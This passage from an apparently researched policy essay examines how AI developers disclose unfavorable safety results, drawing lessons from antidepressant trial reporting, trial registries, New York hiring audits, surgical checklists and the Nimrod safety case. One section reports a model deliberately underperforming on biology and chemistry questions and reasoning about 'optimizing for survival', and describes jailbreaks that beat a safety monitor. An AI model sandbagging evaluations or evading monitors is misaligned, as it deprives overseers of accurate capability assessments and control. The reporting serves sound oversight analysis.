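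xAI could fairly argue that lies told in conversation reveal little about how a coding tool behaves. But it had adopted the rule only a week earlier and could have written an exemption then. The case clearly shows a developer declaring a threshold inapplicable. It isn't evidence of hidden results, since the critics had the score.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a figure of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but also describes it as just below the threshold. Those descriptions conflict, because the threshold limits how often a model lies. If 49% were the share of honest answers, the model might have lied in up to 51% of cases and exceeded the limit. The figure is therefore probably a rate of dishonesty.

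On that reading, the model passed by one percentage point. A score so close to the limit could be due to luck, to xAI training the model until it just passed, or to selective reporting. Suppose a model really lies 51% of the time, and each run uses 1,000 new questions. It would score below 50% on about one run in four, so a developer that ran the test five times would have more than a three in four chance of getting a passing score to publish. Nothing suggests that xAI chose among runs, and readers can't tell from a single score which explanation is right. If xAI published the number of runs and the score for each, readers could rule out selective reporting.

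### Pressure at Anthropic

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, changing what its thresholds would trigger.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his reasons in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). His main concern was two higher thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for automated AI research. People at Anthropic generally understood these to require protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without a pause or something close to it.

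The staff who assessed the models therefore knew that declaring one over the threshold could be "extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky also believed the public would gain little, because competitors would carry on. These stakes explain the pressure he described to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He felt similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, though he didn't think it had led to any unreasonable decisions.

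Karnofsky's description of the pressure is strong evidence because it comes from an insider and doesn't flatter his employer. His judgment that no unreasonable calls resulted is weaker evidence because he was judging his own colleagues' decisions. Even if he is right, the overall assessment could still have been biased. Suppose assessors make ten close calls that could each reasonably go either way. Each decision in the company's favor would be defensible, but without bias, all ten would favor the company only about once in a thousand times. An outsider would learn more from a record of the close calls and their outcomes than from a defense of any single decision.

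Anthropic was more willing to act on limited evidence. In May 2025, it activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But the protections were achievable, and he credits the policy with getting the company to build much better defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. This fits the idea that a developer will more readily admit to crossing a threshold when it can manage the consequences.

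Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of its safety goals and Risk Reports that also cover models it uses only internally. It presents the stricter safeguards as industry-wide recommendations. Karnofsky expects the Risk Reports to be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists the incentive not to declare thresholds among Anthropic's justifications for the change. Anthropic's main justification was that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead.

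Critics drew a different lesson from the same admission. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz repeated another writer's argument that if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed, though gracefully. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected the first version to change dramatically, and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses.

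Karnofsky is probably right that people write more honestly about risk when honesty has milder consequences for them, but the critics are right that a threshold loses much of its value if crossing it doesn't require any action. The rewrite doesn't prove that any Anthropic model had crossed the higher thresholds or that the company hid a result. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should now be more willing to report that a model has crossed one.

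### Bad news that developers published

Developers also disclosed many unfavorable results in 2026. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card, for example, reports that testers hired to attack one of the model's safety monitors found six complete universal jailbreaks (methods that worked on all six sample requests) and 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute took only about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries per request.

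Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reported that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI published these findings and released the model anyway, arguing that the jailbreaks took a lot of effort to find and that its other safeguards would catch many of the people who used them.

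OpenAI made a more damaging disclosure in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to further development at that level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. Karnofsky's account suggests that a company would try hard to avoid such an admission. However, the announcement came a month after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was already under scrutiny and a surprise would have been especially harmful.

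By then OpenAI was also describing stronger monitoring than it had in February. In a post about Astra, OpenAI reported that monitors now covered every use of the model as an agent, including in training, and could trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. Such monitoring provides some of the protection critics had said GPT-5.3-Codex needed.

OpenAI also promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities, which would make an unfavorable result harder to keep private.

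### What published results reveal about private ones

These disclosures prove that OpenAI doesn't hide every bad result, but we can't tell from them how many it keeps private. Suppose one developer gets 10 unfavorable results, another gets 40, and each publishes 8. Readers see only the published results and may think the two developers are equally candid.

The published results are also unlikely to be a random sample. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute knew what they had found, so OpenAI would have taken a risk by leaving their results out. The High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex justified safeguards that OpenAI had already spent months building. A developer has the most reason to suppress a result that only its own staff know about and that casts doubt on a planned release. OpenAI's admission that its internal monitoring was weak comes closest to that description, and publishing it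 counts in the company's favor.

Candor also carries legal risk, as California showed when it used OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit. A report with little bad news could therefore mean that the model is safe or that the legal department is cautious.

An auditor with access to a developer's logs could measure directly how selectively the developer publishes its results. The auditor would draw a random sample of completed tests, sort them into published and unpublished, and compare the share of unfavorable results in each group. If 10% of the published results were unfavorable but 40% of the unpublished ones were, the developer would need to explain the difference. Similar shares would be fairly good evidence that its reports give an honest picture of the tests it ran.

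## What disclosure and procedure rules achieved in other fields

Medical researchers have compared the published and unpublished results of drug trials, as an auditor could do with results at an AI company. They could do so because companies that want to sell a new drug in the United States must report their trials of it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if no journal publishes them. Other researchers have studied what happened when governments required companies, hospitals and employers to publish results or follow set procedures.

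### Antidepressant trials in the FDA's files

Before a trial starts, a drug company gives the FDA a plan for exactly how it will collect and analyze the data. Afterwards, it must report the results of the planned analysis and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the company's work. The agency therefore knows which trials took place and what each was supposed to measure.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared this record with the medical journals. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and asked the manufacturers about any they couldn't find.

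| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive against the FDA's verdict | No article found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The journal articles covered 51 trials and presented 94% of them as positive. The FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials positive. In the journals, the drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations, about a third larger than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. Each drug still beat the placebo when all its trials were pooled, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit.

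In each of the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on the outcome named in the plan, and the article presented a different, positive result as the main one. Nine of the 11 left out the planned result. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the comparison to 105 trials, found 10 such cases, and concluded that nobody could have recognized them without the FDA's reviews.

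This casts some doubt on the view that well-designed reports expose weak work. A narrow question such as "Was this the outcome you planned to measure?" might have caught some of the 11 articles, but no article template could have helped with the 23 trials that had no article.

Because the study compares two accounts of the same trials, it can show without a control group that the journals gave a distorted picture. But it can't show who was responsible, since Turner and colleagues didn't know whether companies had failed to submit articles or editors had rejected them. AI developers publish their own model reports, so an editor's rejection couldn't explain an omission. Outsiders can't yet make the same comparison for AI, though. Under California's SB 53, for instance, developers must summarize their assessments afterwards but need not list them beforehand.

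Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, later checked 30 trials, with 13,747 patients, of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Published results agreed with the FDA's verdict for 47% of the negative trials (7 of 15), up from 11% for the older drugs. They exaggerated the drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10.

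In the meantime, trial registration had become a requirement in 2005, and Congress had passed a law on reporting results in 2007. These rules may have helped, but the study can't separate their effect from that of other changes, such as the newer trials being about three times as large. One drug, vilazodone, accounted for five of the eight negative trials that companies or journals still hid or misreported, and with numbers this small, one company's conduct can greatly change the percentage.

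### Choosing the outcome before the results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had publicly registered their outcomes before publication.

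The later trials also provide some evidence about why the rate fell. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If their investigators had been free to switch the main outcome to that measure, almost half the trials might have reported success, which is not far from the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations for the fall. The later trials were about as likely as the earlier ones to compare a treatment with a placebo, so tougher comparisons don't explain it. Unpublished failures don't explain it either, because the institute's large trials nearly always got published. Still, Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

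The study also lists 12 of its 25 registered trials as starting before 1997, the year Congress passed the law that created the registry. These trials can't have been registered before they started, even though they were registered before publication. The study is therefore weaker evidence for commitment in advance than it appears from its headline numbers.

Psychologists have tried a stronger form of commitment, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

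Because journals accept registered reports before the results are known, researchers don't need a positive result to get published, and editors can't reject the article for a dull one. Scheel and colleagues think this plausibly explains part of the gap. But studies weren't randomly assigned to a format, and psychologists may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, such as when they try to replicate a surprising finding.

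Registration would do less for AI testing than for drug trials, because it doesn't prevent carelessness. A careless test for dangerous capabilities is more likely to miss a danger, which gives the developer the result it hopes for, whereas carelessness in a drug trial tends to disappoint the company by hiding a benefit.

Drug regulators face a similar problem in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, because sloppy work in these trials favors the company. In its guidance, the FDA therefore asks for evidence that such a trial could have detected a difference. A positive control would provide the same kind of evidence about an AI test.

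A regulator also cannot copy the incentive that makes registered reports work. A journal can promise authors publication, which is what they want, before the results are in. An AI developer wants to release its model, but nobody can promise that before the test, because the test is meant to inform the decision about whether to release it.

### Who compares the article with the plan

A registered plan is useful only if someone compares it with the published results. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They checked whether each article reported the outcomes specified in the trial's protocol or registry entry before the trial began.

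All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard for trials. CONSORT lets researchers change their outcomes if the article discloses and explains the change. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that broke this rule. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new.

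The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, a task that had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. They also said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, although the articles included new ones.

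Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that researchers sometimes plan badly and that registry entries can be vague or out of date. The objection had some merit, since the team found one trial with three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period. But CONSORT already deals with bad plans by letting researchers change them if they disclose the changes.

Goldacre and colleagues show that undisclosed switching was common even at prestigious journals that had publicly supported a rule against it. They had no unregistered trials for comparison, so their study can't show whether registration improved reporting. They also didn't judge the reasons for the changes. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found that 74% of the late-stage trials they examined, all published in 2016 and 2017,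 had at least one discrepancy between the results in the registry and those in the article.

The public registry did let outsiders prove that an article had departed from the plan. But the editors could have made the comparison before publication, when they could still insist on a correction. An AI regulator would need to make the same comparison before release, and quickly. At the COMPare team's pace, checking a model report with 20 benchmarks would take 20 to 140 hours of expert work, which may be more than the time between the final tests and the release.

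### A reporting law without fines

The 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Disputes over which trials it covered lasted until new regulations took effect in 2017. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial that breaks the rule.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 16, 2019. Sponsors had submitted results for 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% in total, which left 1,523 trials with no results. Compliance had stopped improving in mid-2018. Fines of $10,000 a day per trial could have totaled more than $15 million a day, but there was no sign that the FDA had taken any action. DeVito and colleagues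 concluded that the lack of enforcement probably explained the poor compliance.

Much of the non-compliance with the law may have come from organizations that lacked the staff or routines to report results, so a wish to hide bad results is not the full explanation. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-industry sponsors. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, and the US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31.4% on time. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

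The record is better for trials that companies used to get a product approved. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* covers 165 trials behind high-risk heart devices that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2020. Sponsors had posted results for 15% of the trials from before the law (7 of 48) and 84% of those from after it (98 of 117). This comparison can't prove that the law caused the increase, and it includes only devices that won approval. Still, the increase is consistent with companies taking more care over their reporting duties when they need something from the regulator.

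The FDA has since done more, but slowly. It issued its first public notice of noncompliance in 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*. By spring 2026, it had sent 8 formal notices and 232 preliminary ones, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that when campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency agreed to publish the preliminary notices but declined to commit to penalties.

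On March 30, 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. The letters asked for voluntary compliance. The FDA put the share of trials without results at 29.6%. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results* notes that the agency didn't disclose the period it had examined, so the figure can't show whether reporting has improved since 2019.

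DeVito and colleagues measured how many sponsors complied. They could not measure the effect of fines because they found none to study. Their results still suggest that raising California's maximum penalty for AI developers would achieve little unless developers expected the state to impose it.

### New York City's hiring audits

DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results because the registry lists each trial and when it ended. The law also requires sponsors to keep their entries accurate, so an outsider who sees that a trial's results are overdue can usually call it a violation.

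Since July 5, 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring decisions to have those tools independently audited for bias (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). Employers must also post the audit results and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers have wide discretion to judge whether theirs does. An employer that posts nothing may therefore be breaking the law, using a tool it considers exempt, or using no tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

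Nearly all the audits that employers did post met a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases, with each group's selection rate at more than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them, or the tools may have been fair. Readers of the published audits can't tell which, for the same reason that readers of the antidepressant articles couldn't tell how many trials had failed.

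Even a posted audit can be hard to interpret. The city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Employers may also exclude some historical data if they disclose the exclusion.

Wright and colleagues' survey can't measure the compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. It also wasn't designed to measure whether the audits reduced bias.

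Laws on advanced AI mostly avoid the problem of scope, because there are few large developers and SB 53 applies above a fixed amount of computing power. But a model report that contains no test of some dangerous ability is ambiguous in the same way. A regulator could remove much of the doubt by requiring an entry for each risk, even when the entry is "we ran no test."

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

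Hospitals provide the best-known evidence on what happens when a procedure spreads from enthusiasts to everyone. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff go through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and have given any antibiotics on time.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) describes the introduction of a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covers 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* gives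 the size of the Ontario sample.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,360 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| How hospitals adopted it | Local teams introduced it as part of the study | Hospitals adopted it under a provincial reporting requirement |

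Deaths fell by 47% in the eight hospitals but by only 8.5% in Ontario, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in well over 90% of operations.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial on the Ontario study that the checklist had probably failed there because staff weren't really using it. If so, Ontario's near-perfect compliance figures were documentation theater, because staff were ticking the boxes without taking the steps that protect patients. Leape also thought that hospitals needed more time and help to change how their surgical teams worked, whereas the study compared the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with the three months after.

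The other possibility is that the original study overstated the benefit. It had no control hospitals, so anything else that improved during the study would have made the checklist look more effective, including the extra care staff take when they know researchers are watching. Ontario's patients were also at much lower risk, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. The Ontario results are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about 20%, which would be worthwhile, but not with a fall of nearly half.

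Neither study can settle the dispute, because both compare results before and after adoption without a control group. Later research is just as mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% while the overall death rate hardly changed. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links checklist use to 62% fewer deaths, but staff may be less likely to complete a checklist in an emergency, when patients are already more likely to die.

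Some of the checklist's original supporters accepted that large-scale adoption had produced uneven results. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes a twelve-part program to change how surgical teams behave, which a team that included Haynes designed and offered to every hospital in South Carolina. Hospitals joined voluntarily, so those that took part may have been better run than the rest.

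The Ontario study is a reason for caution about self-reported compliance with a process-based AI standard. Because hospitals count deaths, researchers could discover that high compliance had brought little measurable benefit. AI regulators have no comparable statistic for missed capabilities. Surgeons also know how most of the checklist's items protect patients, which is less clear for the items in a model report.

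### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, a document that is supposed to identify an aircraft's hazards and show that they are under control. BAE Systems and a project team at the ministry had written it, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to find out what had gone wrong.

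Haddon-Cave (2009) concluded in *The Nimrod Review* that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard he linked to the crash, but had given its customer the impression that the work was complete. Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. As a result, the work became what Haddon-Cave called a "tickbox" exercise in his summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*.

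QinetiQ, the independent adviser, didn't catch any of this. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to read BAE Systems' reports and had sent a poorly briefed representative to a crucial meeting, yet still supported signing off the work. Supporters of independent checking can correctly reply that QinetiQ never did the checking, but an AI law that requires an outside assessor without requiring the assessor to test anything could produce the same result.

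The exercise also used up effort that could have gone into safety. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million. Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them, and proposed shorter "risk cases". According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, these should be, among other things, succinct, home-grown and "document-lite". In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) argued that whether building a safety case is tedious or rewarding depends on people's attitude. He is probably right, but regulators can't use a standard to mandate attitudes.

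A single disaster can't show how often safety cases become mere paperwork, because the ones that work don't lead to inquiries. The Review is much better evidence about what happened in this case, because Haddon-Cave's team could examine the documents and question the people who wrote them. His conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash is a well-informed judgment about something that never happened.

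An AI developer could easily repeat the Nimrod team's central assumption and expect a new model to be safe because the last one caused no disaster. The developer would have less reason to assume this than the Nimrod team did, since a new model may have abilities the last one lacked. Negligence would also be harder to prove afterwards, because tests for dangerous abilities are still immature, whereas engineers could have found the Nimrod's fire hazard with existing methods. A regulator could still check whether the developer left risks unassessed and whether the outside reviewer read the full report, since neither check depends on how good the tests are.
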